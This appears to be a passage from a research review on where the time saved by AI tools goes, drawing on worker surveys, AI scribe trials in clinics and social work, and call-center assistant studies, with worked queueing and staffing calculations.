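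The 2% limit doesn't rule out workers getting some of the gains. A worker who saves 3% of their hours and gets a raise worth half of that earns 1.5% more, which is below the limit.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) estimated that 3 to 7% of workers' productivity gains were passed on to them as higher wages. With average time savings of 2.8%, that comes to no more than 0.2% of pay, or about six cents an hour for someone earning $30. The March 2026 version follows workers for six more months, to December 2024, and still finds no effect on earnings. However, it can rule out only effects larger than 2%, compared with 1% in the earlier version, and its main text no longer gives a pass-through rate. The earlier figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

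Humlum and Vestergaard could not test whether profits or revenue rose because their company accounts end in 2022. The study therefore cannot show whether employers kept the rest of the gains. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may overestimate how much time they save, in which case there was less to share. They also suggest that workers accept unchanged pay because AI makes the job easier or more interesting.

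Some workers may have gained by changing jobs. AI users who switched occupations saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Part of that gap probably isn't due to AI, since people often change occupations for better pay. Users most often moved into IT support and office work, and the researchers found no such effect in licensed occupations such as teaching. Nursing also requires a license, so this route is unlikely to help an aide who wants to become a nurse.

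### A US technology company: more work

Of the three studies, only the one by Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan involved watching people work. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, the fieldwork ran from April through December 2025, with two days of observation a week. The researchers also interviewed more than 40 people in areas such as engineering, product, design and operations.

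Ye told Counts that work intensified in three ways. People took on tasks that they would once have left to a colleague or that nobody would have tried. They also worked during pauses in their day, sending prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. And they did more at once, leaving AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Ye and Ranganathan, quoted in Willison (2026), add that people revived long-postponed tasks because AI could "handle them" in the background.

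At the time, people described momentum and a sense that they could do new things. Looking back, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye warns that employers may treat the extra output as normal and then expect more. The machinists Burawoy studied held back their output to prevent this, but the technology staff did not, perhaps because the extra work felt like their own idea.

The study shows how work can intensify but not how common this is. It covers one company, has no comparison group, and was still in progress when Ye described it. Some of its findings apply to care work better than others. A home-care aide with a work phone could easily end up filling pauses with messages, but cannot take on a nurse's tasks just because a chatbot explains them.

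### Why the answers differ

| Study | Workers | How researchers learned where the time went | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and Oh | All major occupation groups, mid-2025 | Workers estimated time and output separately | Longer or better contact with clients |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 11 occupations, late 2024 | Workers said what they expected to do; official records gave pay and hours | Whether workers did what they expected |
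| Ye and Ranganathan | One US company, April to December 2025 | Observation and interviews | How common the pattern is |

Much of the disagreement among the three studies may come from their questions, since the same worker could produce a different result in each. Suppose AI saves an office worker 18 minutes on her daily reports, and she spends six drinking coffee and 12 on overdue filing. In the Korean survey, she would say she spends less time on reports but writes the same number, which would look like leisure. In the Danish survey, she would probably tick "other tasks" and might not count the coffee as a break. If Ye visited her office six months later, she might find that the manager now expected the filing to be up to date every day.

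People may also be less willing to report some uses of saved time than others. Even in a confidential survey, reporting more breaks is close to admitting idleness, whereas reporting that a task takes less time sounds competent. This would make the Danish figure for breaks too low, though neither survey can show by how much.

Workers' control over their workload also affects where saved time goes. The technology staff could create new work for themselves, so AI led them to do more. A salaried worker with a fixed target can finish early and rest. Call-center agents usually can't do either, because software sends the next call when the last one ends. If this explanation is right, the Korean result should not hold in a busy call center, and the intensification that Ye and Ranganathan saw would occur there only if a manager imposed it.

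National differences may also play a part, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate their effect. Timing is a clearer problem, because the Danish survey took place before AI tools that carry out long tasks by themselves were common, while some of the technology staff were already running several at once. None of the three studies covers anything after 2025.

### Older evidence on technology and effort

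Economists studied whether technology makes people work harder long before chatbots existed. *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense?* (Green, 2002) used a 1998 survey in which British managers reported how effort had changed at their workplaces. It found that changes in technology and work organization were a main reason work had intensified. Weaker unions and growing use of temporary workers also contributed, but much less.

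Green called this "effort-biased technological change", meaning innovation that raises the output of hard workers more than that of others. Computers could send people work without gaps and show managers who was slow, and call centers used them for both. In professional jobs, managers could not easily dictate methods but could still speed up the flow of clients, which Green saw especially in public services. He also noted that laptops and mobile phones let people work on trains and at home, much as the technology staff later sent prompts in the evening.

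Green and colleagues found that new technology, reorganization, the growing need to learn new things, and more self-employment together accounted for 51% of the rise in British work intensity between 2001 and 2017. Technology alone therefore explains less than 51% of the rise.

Work intensity in the UK fell after 2017. In *Is the Job Quality Gender Gap Narrowing?*, Green, Davies and colleagues used the 2024 Skills and Employment Survey to show that it had returned to its 2006 level, though it was still well above that of 1992. The share of men who had to work fast for at least three-quarters of their time rose from 21% in 1992 to 44% in 2017, then fell to 37% in 2024. Computers became more important at work between 2017 and 2024, so more technology does not always mean harder work. The pandemic also happened in this period, which makes it difficult to say what caused the decline.

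The same survey is too early to show how AI affects effort. *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?*, by Henseke, Davies and colleagues, reports that the share of British workers using AI rose from 15% to 24% between the third quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024. AI use was higher in jobs that required working at very high speed and to tight deadlines most of the time. AI may have sped up these jobs, or people under pressure may have been quicker to try it. In a German employee survey by BAuA, the federal institute for occupational safety, people who had increased their use of AI reported more autonomy but also higher work intensity, and the direction of cause is similarly unclear.

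British workers have lost much of their say over how they work. According to WISERD's *Who's thriving, who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table*, 62% of employees in 1992 had "a great deal of influence" over their choice of tasks, methods and level of effort, compared with 44% in 2012 and 34% in 2024. Most of this decline came before generative AI, but it means that fewer workers can decide how to use any time AI saves.

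### The gap in direct care

Very little of this evidence covers people who provide hands-on care. None of the 11 Danish occupations involves such work. Suh and Oh's breakdown of time savings by occupation includes just 26 health, social and religious professionals, and 98 service workers of all kinds. In Britain, 15% of workers in public services used AI, but that figure combines health with education and public administration.

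The Danish teachers are probably the closest comparison to care workers. Like nurses, they spend much of the day with the people they serve, and almost all of those under collective agreements have their pay set centrally. They saved about three minutes in an eight-hour day. A care aide who writes very little would probably save even less with a general chatbot. Software that writes visit notes could save much more, as researchers have found by measuring clinicians' time directly.

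Trends in the wider workforce may not apply to care either. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, reports that work intensity in Europe is getting worse for women and better for men, and most care workers are women. British data show no such gap between men and women. *Work Intensity in Britain* (Green, Felstead and colleagues) found that between 2012 and 2017 fewer private-sector workers were putting in much more effort than their jobs required, but the number did not fall similarly in the public sector, where many British nurses and social workers work.

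A survey designed for care would instead have to ask how many clients a worker saw, how long each visit lasted, whether the worker took a break, and when they actually stopped working. The last question would show reductions in unpaid note-writing, which don't appear in payroll records.

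## AI note-taking in clinics and social work

The Korean and Danish surveys relied on workers' guesses about their own time. Researchers can measure time more accurately in clinics because the electronic health record logs how long a clinician spends on each note. Studies based on these logs, or on observers with timers, show that clinicians using an AI scribe save a modest amount of time and often feel much less exhausted. Almost no studies have measured how the saved time is used, so this has to be inferred from visit counts, after-hours work, and what clinicians and patients report.

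### From recording to signature

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a physician using an AI scribe first asks everyone in the room for consent, then starts recording on a smartphone. A draft note appears in the patient's record soon after the conversation, and the physician reviews, edits and signs it. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, discussed below, describes this routine. One program turns the speech into text, and a language model rewrites the transcript as a clinical note. Producing the draft takes 10 to 30 seconds at Singapore General Hospital, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026).

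Checking the draft takes longer. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues interviewed Dutch general practitioners (GPs) who had to adjust nearly every summary (*Ambient scribe in general practice*, 2026). Almost all of them typed the physical examination themselves because the software summarized it badly. Drafts also tended to be worse for phone calls, follow-up visits and patients with several complaints. A few GPs who used to type while the patient undressed now spent that time waiting, so they could not use some of the time the software saved them.

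Clinicians in an Australian trial accepted 58% of drafts unchanged, according to *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*. The drafts may have been good, or the clinicians may have checked them only lightly. In a Los Angeles trial, the most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns. Omissions are hard to catch because every sentence on the screen may be correct, and the physician has to remember what is missing.

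How much time an AI scribe saves also depends on what it replaces. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that physicians in one emergency department spent 4.3 minutes in adult patients' notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. The same software may save time for a physician who used to type everything but slow down a colleague who had a human scribe.

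AI scribes save much less time in practice than in simulations. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that a scribe cut documentation time by 69% in a simulated primary care clinic. Most estimates from working clinics are below 20%.

### Two randomized trials

Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. The 1.7% reduction with DAX could easily have been due to chance.

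The saving was small in absolute terms. Physicians with the AI scribe Nabla took 41 seconds less per note than before, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, but those without a scribe also sped up, by 18 seconds. The difference is 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over a day with 20 notes. Without a control group, the estimated saving would have been almost twice as large. However, physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per note drafted with the scribe.

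Compared with the control group, physicians' self-reported work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla on a scale from 0 to 4, although the Nabla result could be due to chance. DAX saved no measurable time but brought at least as much relief as Nabla, which did save time. Physicians may have found it less tiring to correct a note than to reconstruct a conversation from memory. They also knew which group they were in, and people may rate their work more favorably for a while after getting a promising new tool.

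A trial run from the University of Wisconsin found larger savings. All 66 practitioners started using Abridge's AI scribe during a 24-week period, in three groups with randomly assigned start times (a stepped-wedge design). With the scribe, they spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Professional fulfillment rose slightly, but not by enough to count as a clear effect.

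*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) gives some reasons for caution. After-hours work seemed to fall by half an hour a day, but removing the most extreme 3% of observations shrank the reduction to 11 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The saving in note-writing time held up under a similar check. The trial also admitted only people willing to use the software, and they used it for about 71% of their notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA, which probably explains part of the gap between the two trials.

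Afshar and Baumann also report that the health system had been paying for virtual scribes, who write notes remotely, for 250 clinicians. After the AI scribe spread to 556 clinicians, only 35 still used a virtual scribe, and costs had fallen by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who stopped using one. The employer captured this saving, and the trial did not measure exhaustion among the virtual scribes whose work the AI scribe replaced.

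### Half a visit a week

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren et al., 2026), the largest study of AI scribes, covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received access to a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. It compared changes in these clinicians' time use with changes among colleagues without access. The table gives the differences per eight hours of scheduled patient care, except for visits, which are weekly. An asterisk marks a difference that could be zero.

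| Adopters | Documentation (min) | All record work (min) | After-hours record work (min) | Visits per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −16.0 | −13.4 | −3.1* | +0.49 |
| Primary care | −26.9 | −25.0 | −3.4* | +0.18* |
| Medical specialties | −12.5 | −9.9 | −2.6* | +0.67 |
| Attending (senior) physicians | −13.3 | −8.2 | +0.2* | +0.24* |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −27.6 | −39.3 | −19.7 | +1.94 |

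Primary care clinicians saved twice as much documentation time as the medical specialists but did not clearly increase their visits. The number of visits probably depended more on open appointment slots and patients waiting to fill them than on time saved.

Labor process theory predicts that workers who are harder to replace will keep more of the time they save. As predicted, senior physicians added fewer visits than nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who took on almost two more a week. But the nurse practitioners and physician assistants also cut their after-hours record work by about 20 minutes per eight scheduled hours, while that of senior physicians did not change. The theory does not explain well why the group that added more visits also saved more time after hours.

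Putting these results through the time ledger requires assuming that an adopter has 24 scheduled hours a week and that a visit takes 30 minutes. Documentation then falls by 48 minutes a week, but total record work falls by only 40, so about 8 minutes goes back into other record work. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians used such time to check documentation, answer patients' messages or deal with test results. The extra half-visit takes about 15 minutes.

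The assumption about scheduled hours matters a good deal. Adopters averaged about 27 visits a week, which at 30 minutes each would fill only 13 or 14 hours, so the table also shows a 14-hour week.

| Minutes per week | 24 scheduled hours | 14 scheduled hours |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation time saved | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| Returned to other record work | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Extra visits | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Not accounted for | 25.5 | 8.7 |

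In the 24-hour week, more than half of the saved time, about 25 minutes, has no known use. Clinicians may have spent it talking to patients, resting, or doing work outside the record, none of which Rotenstein and colleagues measured. About nine of those minutes could have gone to shorter evenings, if the small drop in after-hours work is real. The 25-minute estimate is very uncertain, and ranges from 3 to 48 minutes between the least and most favorable ends of the study's ranges for record time and visits.

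The sum is also weak because it combines separate calculations. The time estimates hold the number of visits constant, so they leave out the record work that an extra half visit would bring. In a 24-hour week, adopters averaged about 45 minutes in the record per visit, so half a visit could add up to 22 minutes and use up nearly all of the remainder. The added time is probably smaller, since some record work happens during the visit itself and the researchers got similar results without holding visits constant.

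Adopters also chose to adopt at four of the five sites. Comparing each clinician with their own past removes lasting differences between people, but not changes that happened to coincide with signing up. A physician who was about to open more appointments, for example, may have wanted a scribe for that reason. The unadjusted averages raise a related doubt. Adopters' documentation time fell by about seven minutes per eight scheduled hours, while that of their colleagues rose by about seven, so half of the raw gap came from people without a scribe. Their weekly visits fell too, from 28.2 to 26.8, and the estimated half-visit gain means only that they fell less than expected. (These averages understate the change among adopters, because the "after" period began when the first clinician at each site got access.)

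The extra visits and any changes in billing were worth an estimated $167 per adopter per month at 2025 Medicare rates. If all of that money came from the roughly two extra visits a month, each visit would have brought in about $79. Some of it may instead reflect billing codes that pay more, and UCSF researchers who found larger revenue gains could not separate the two explanations either. The estimate leaves out the price of the software, so it does not show whether the hospitals made a net gain.

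None of the five health systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. UCSF did not tie use of the tool to productivity targets. TechTarget's *Providence Health's ACI test shows burnout improvements* quotes an executive at Providence, another US health system, as saying of its scribes, "We didn't roll this out as a productivity thing." So for the most part, clinicians decided how to use the time they saved. This may not last. Rotenstein and colleagues have solid estimates for only about five months after adoption, and managers may need longer than that to notice the savings and redesign schedules.

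### Evenings and exhaustion

Less after-hours work would be the most obvious gain for doctors who write notes at home, but the evidence is mixed. In Providence's randomized trial, clinicians spent an average of 2.5 fewer hours a week on after-hours documentation. The five-site study found no clear change, and neither did *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which compared 125 scribe users at the University of Chicago with 478 similar colleagues. The users spent 2.4 fewer minutes in the record per appointment, while the length and number of appointments did not change. At the group's average of 105 appointments a month, that saves about four hours, but the study does not show how they used the time.

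Clinicians are poor judges of how much time they save. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), UCSF researchers compared physicians' survey answers about their scribes with health record logs. Most physicians (86.5%) believed that the scribe reduced their documentation time, but the size of the reduction they perceived had no clear relationship to the size in the logs. A physician with no measured change still had a 31% chance of reporting a significant reduction. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that logs in another medical group showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, while most clinicians reported saving hours a week. The logs covered only frequent users and the surveys covered everyone, which if anything makes the mismatch more striking. These findings are also a reason to distrust the savings that Korean and Danish workers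 reported, though those workers used different tools.

The relief from burnout seems more robust than the time savings, although studies without a control group probably exaggerate it. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians at six health systems, with no comparison group, and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Burnout did not change significantly in the medical group whose clinicians saved 13.6 minutes a day. The two randomized trials are better evidence, and both found less exhaustion.

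Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-site study, thinks the modest time savings are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout found in other studies. A likely explanation is that each minute of work takes less effort when clinicians no longer have to remember the conversation and type at the same time. If so, workers have gained something that measures of time saved don't capture, and they could easily lose it. The UCSF researchers warn that asking physicians to see more patients could offset this gain, but a hospital needs more billable work to earn a financial return on the software.

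### Whether patients got more attention

If Folbre's argument is right, carers who are attached to their clients will spend with them some of the time that AI note-taking saves. Appointments did not get longer in Chicago, the Netherlands or Singapore, but the amount of attention clinicians gave patients during them may have changed.

Tan and colleagues observed nine clinicians in their consulting rooms in Singapore, each for one session with an AI scribe and one without. With the scribe, documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, and the share of the consultation clinicians spent looking at the patient rose from 69.6% to 77.1%. Total time per patient did not change significantly, but the average consultation was slightly shorter with the scribe, so clinicians looked at each patient for only about 24 seconds longer. All nine were experienced users who chose which sessions to have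 observed, so the tool probably performed near its best.

In the Dutch study, observers timed 535 consultations by 12 GPs, some still in training. Documentation time fell by 43 seconds per consultation, but patients' ratings of communication and of their relationship with the GP did not improve. Almost all the GPs had barely typed during consultations before, so they had little screen time to cut. Most patients noticed no difference, although some felt they got more attention. The GPs said they ran less behind schedule. One used the time to address more complaints in a single consultation, and others used it for practice-related tasks.

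One Dutch GP also became less likely to make small talk because, the GP said, it made the scribe's summaries less accurate. For a lonely patient, such conversation may be a large part of the visit's value.

American patients have given more positive answers. In a network of emergency departments, 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening when the clinician used a scribe, compared with 76.6% otherwise, according to *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*. Patients whose clinicians used a scribe were no more likely to recommend the department, and differences in staffing or crowding could have influenced the scores. Patients in the Wisconsin trial described their clinicians as more present and their explanations as clearer, but researchers interviewed only 20 of the 856 people they invited. A registered re-analysis of the UCLA trial will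 compare patients' experience of physicians with and without a scribe, according to ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*. It should be a stronger test because the trial assigned scribes at random.

### Nurses

Hospital nurses, unlike doctors, do much of their documentation in flowsheets, which are grids for vital signs, fluids and safety checks. They often fill these in while moving between patients. There is little good evidence so far on how much of this work software can save.

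Researchers observed 52 registered nurses in 14 German long-term care homes before and after the nurses began using an AI speech assistant. Documentation time per morning shift fell by about 15 minutes, or 28%. Nurses were more satisfied with the documentation system, but not with their workplace. The study had no control group. EMJ's *AI Speech Assistant Saves Nursing Time* notes that researchers cannot establish the net saving until they account for time spent on infection control. Nobody has yet shown whether any of the saved time went to residents.

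Hospital managers have shown more interest in the financial value. A US case study estimated that ambient notes would save 36.3 minutes per 12-hour nursing shift if a whole health system did as well as its leading units, according to HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing*. The researchers called savings of this size "economically actionable". Across 20 nurses, the savings add up to slightly more than one full shift, so an employer could in principle schedule 19 nurses instead. But the saved minutes come in short pieces scattered across 20 people, so cutting a nurse could leave fewer nurses free when a patient needs help.

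A stepped-wedge trial at the University of Wisconsin should provide better evidence. It began in May 2026 with plans to enroll 250 inpatient nursing staff and was due to finish in December, according to Tundra Space's *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time*. It will measure time spent on flowsheets and nurses' well-being.

### Social work

British social workers have taken up AI transcription quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body on data and AI, found that 85 local authorities were using it in social care, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A typical tool, Beam's Magic Notes, records a meeting between a social worker and a client and produces a transcript and summary. In Newcastle City Council's version, staff review and edit these, then copy them into the case management system.

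Reported savings in social work are much larger than in clinics. Coram (2025) reports that social workers in a pilot in Kingston, south-west London, completed case notes and assessments 50 to 60% faster. Supervision write-ups fell from 40 minutes to under 10. Social Work Today's *AI Slashes Admin Time in Half for Ealing Council* reports a 48% fall in administrative time across 150 meetings, and Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* reports a 63% fall in a four-month trial. Social care assessments can be long, so there may be more time to save than on a four-minute clinic note. But these figures come from councils that had chosen the tool and from the company that sells it. Estimates for clinics shrank considerably when checked with control groups and activity logs, so the social work figures are unlikely to hold up in full.

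Kingston also shows how the purpose of freed time can change after a tool arrives. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* describes a pilot meant to let social workers focus on direct client care. The vendor's later account is titled *How Kingston Council managed to grow caseloads without increasing workload*. Demand for new cases was growing by 14% a year, and the council could not afford to expand its teams. The council reported early signs that each practitioner was saving up to four hours a week. In a 37-hour week, that leaves room for about 12% more cases if every case takes the same time, which is less than one year's growth in demand. The extra people served benefit, and so does the council, which avoids hiring, but existing clients benefit only if some of the saved time is left over.

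Kent County Council has given the tool to 1,100 social care staff, and Beam says the rollout could still show how they use the time saved. They may complete more assessments, work less after hours or spend more time with clients. The council can decide much of this in advance by setting how many cases each social worker carries.

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a UK community interest company. Almost all of the social workers said that AI transcription tools brought meaningful benefits (Government Technology, *AI transcription in social work saving time*). They reported time savings, better relationships with clients and a better balance between work and home (Information for Practice, *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*).

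Managers bought the tools mainly because of tight budgets, staff shortages and administrative burdens, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Councils then evaluated efficiency but not the effect on people receiving care. The main evidence that clients got more attention therefore comes from social workers, with very little from clients themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants councils to define the intended outcomes when they buy such tools, Social Work Today reports. That would at least make it harder to promise longer visits and then give social workers larger caseloads instead.

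Clients also bear much of the risk. CARE reports that some official records have included false warnings of suicidal ideation. Such errors can stay on a person's record for years and influence decisions about their care or their children. Social workers take full responsibility for what the tool produces, but they differ widely in how reliable they think it is, according to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Some are therefore likely to check drafts much more carefully than others.

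Researchers at York Law School's Administrative Fairness Lab found that people were fairly happy with a digital scribe in a needs assessment if a human checked the output, but strongly disliked the idea if nobody did. Careful checking takes time that could otherwise go to extra cases. If a council counts all the time the scribe saves when it sets caseloads, social workers have to check the notes during their breaks or evenings, or check them less.

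## AI assistance in call centers and customer chat

Call centers time their workers far more closely than clinics do, though some health advice lines time their nurses' calls in much the same way. Managers especially watch average handle time, which is the mean time an agent spends on one contact, and occupancy, which is the share of logged-in time an agent spends handling contacts. The remaining logged-in time is slack. The software logs behind these figures record how fast agents work but not what they earn.

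### An assistant trained on the best agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a large US software company and the outsourcing firms it used. Most worked in the Philippines. The agents answered chat questions from American small-business owners, often about payroll, taxes or account access, and chats averaged about 40 minutes.

The vendor of the AI assistant fine-tuned an early GPT language model on customer-service chats, marking those by top performers. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agent could see the suggestions and links, and agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average.

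Most of the rollout took place in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions, so members of the same team started at different times, and the researchers could compare agents who had the tool with colleagues still waiting for it. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour, or 0.30 more on a base of 1.97. Managers decided who went first, and the agents who got the tool had been more productive to begin with, so the researchers compared each agent with their own earlier record. They also repeated the analysis using the date each agent's team started, which managers could less easily match to one person's performance, and found a larger effect.

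Faster work explains only part of the extra output. Chats became 8.5% shorter, which by itself would let an agent handle about 9% more of them. Chats per hour rose by 15%, so agents must also have handled more chats at once or waited less between them. The averages imply that an agent had about 1.7 chats open at a time before getting the tool and 1.8 afterward. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure effort, but the rest of the gain looks like work intensification unless the assistant also made it easier to follow two conversations.

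Novices gained the most from the AI tool. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Among the best agents, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly, perhaps because they accepted adequate suggestions instead of working out better replies.

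Some of the improvement came from agents learning. During the assistant's occasional outages, agents who had used it for three months still worked faster than they had before they got it, provided they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. The less-skilled agents also began to write more like the best ones, which supports Tholen and Westwood's argument that the tool makes top agents' skills less scarce.

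The job may also have become more pleasant. Customers' messages became more positive by half a standard deviation, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%. Among agents with less than six months' service, the share who left fell from 25% to 15%. The turnover result is less certain, because managers may have given the tool to agents they expected to stay.

### Who gained from the extra output

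Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer work hours. They do not know whether it did so, because they had no data on wages or total hiring. Their information on pay came from managers, who said that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's earnings. The bonuses usually depended on chats per hour and the share of problems resolved.

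Suppose bonuses are 30% of pay and rise in proportion to output. A 15% rise in output then raises pay by 4.5% and cuts labor cost per problem by 9%. Agents receive 30% of the gain, compared with the 22% Schmidt received for his pig iron. If bonuses do not rise, labor cost per problem falls by 13% and agents receive none of the gain.

The managers believed that bonuses may have gone up, but warned that the increase might not last because call centers commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them. Higher targets would hurt the best agents most. The assistant had been trained on their chats, but their own output had not risen, so they would earn less for the same work.

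Customers got an answer 3.7 minutes sooner and were about as satisfied as before. Nobody knows whether the company's prices changed. The employers probably also saved on recruitment, since industry estimates put the cost of losing an agent at $10,000 to $20,000, though it may be lower in the Philippines.

The tool predated ChatGPT by two years and could only suggest replies, whereas newer systems conduct whole conversations. The 15% productivity gain measured with it is therefore a poor forecast of what current software would do.

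### Smaller effects in shorter chats

A later randomized trial found a much smaller gain in speed. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 recently hired agents for four weeks in early 2024. The agents handled refunds, exchanges and similar problems, often in several chats at once. The assistant proposed a diagnosis and a solution.

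Agents with access to AI suggestions finished chats 1.1% faster, saving about five seconds on an average chat of just under eight minutes. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Agents used a suggestion in about one chat in five, and the estimated effect of using one was about four times as large as the effect of having access.

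The assistant could save agents less time here than at the software company. A chatbot had already tried to solve each problem before an agent saw it, and agents sometimes had to wait for a seller or another department to approve a solution. Diagnosing a problem faster does not shorten that wait.

With the assistant, the best fifth of Alibaba's agents received lower ratings, and more of their customers contacted support again. These agents also spent longer away from each chat before returning to it, which suggests that the assistant disrupted how they handled several conversations at once. Both studies found that AI assistance narrowed the gap between agents partly by lowering quality at the top.

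### How a shorter call can mean a busier agent

Whether faster handling makes an agent's day easier depends on how many agents the employer keeps. Call centers plan staffing around the load, which is the number of contacts per hour multiplied by the average handle time in hours. If 240 customers call every hour and each call takes five minutes, the load is 20 hours of work per hour, enough to keep 20 agents constantly busy. With 24 agents, each is busy 83% of the time, a measure called occupancy, and has about ten minutes of slack per hour.

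Now suppose AI cuts handle time by 15%, to 4.25 minutes, so the load falls to 17. The table shows what happens if the employer keeps all 24 agents or cuts some of them.

| | Load | Agents | Occupancy | Slack per agent, per hour | Average wait for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 20 | 24 | 83% | 10 min | 22 sec |
| Tool, no cuts | 17 | 24 | 71% | 17.5 min | 3 sec |
| Tool, three agents cut | 17 | 21 | 81% | 11 min | 17 sec |
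| Tool, four agents cut | 17 | 20 | 85% | 9 min | 33 sec |

The waits come from the Erlang C formula, a standard model in which calls arrive at random, wait in a single line and never hang up:

average wait = P × handle time / (agents − load)

Here P is the chance that a caller has to wait, which depends on the load and the number of agents. Before the tool is introduced, P is about 30%, so the average wait is 0.30 × 300 seconds / 4, or roughly 22 seconds.

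If the employer keeps everyone, the agents get more rest and customers hardly wait, but payroll stays the same. Cutting three agents removes almost exactly the time the tool freed, saves 12.5% of labor cost, and leaves everyone else slightly better off. Cutting a fourth saves another 4%, but the remaining agents then have less slack than before the tool, and customers wait 50% longer. Management chooses among these outcomes unless a union contract limits job cuts.

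Average handle time with the tool looks the same in all three cases, so a company that reports only a 15% fall in handle time has not shown whether its agents are more rested or more tired.

Customers wait longer when the pool of agents is smaller, even if each agent is just as busy. Suppose the original center splits into two separate teams of 12, each taking half the calls. Occupancy is still 83%, but the average wait rises from 22 seconds to 67. The team of 24, with a load of 20, had four spare agents on average, while each team of 12, with a load of 10, has only two. The number of callers at any moment typically varies by about the square root of the load, so halving the load reduces this variation only from 4.5 callers to 3.2. A smaller team is therefore more likely to have all its agents busy when the next call comes in.

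When a chatbot takes half the calls and a smaller human team answers the rest, the employer can keep waits short only by giving the remaining agents more idle time between calls than the old team had. If it keeps them as busy as the old team, customers wait longer.

### When software takes the easy contacts

The remaining calls may also be harder. Suppose half of the 240 calls take three minutes and the other half take seven, for an average of five. If a bot takes all the short ones, the number of calls halves, but the load falls only from 20 to 14 because the remaining 120 calls take seven minutes each. If a manager then halves the staff to 12, the queue will grow indefinitely.

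With 17 agents, occupancy is 82%, almost the same as before, and each agent still has about ten minutes of slack per hour. But an agent who used to spend 35 minutes of each hour on hard calls and 15 on easy ones now spends 49 on hard calls and none on easy ones. Occupancy does not measure this kind of work intensification, and neither does the working share in the time ledger.

A second trial at Alibaba tested part of this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 agents during the second half of August 2024. For 302 of them, an AI system conducted standard chats by itself while the agent supervised and took over when necessary. Agents still handled all other chats themselves. The table compares chats that the AI began with similar chats that a person handled from start to finish. (The durations convert the paper's logarithmic estimates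 into ordinary percentages, so they differ from the figures it prints.)

| How the chat ended | Share of AI chats | Duration | Customer rating, out of 5 | Repeat contact within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Agent chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | Possibly lower |
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
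| Software flagged an unhappy customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 points |

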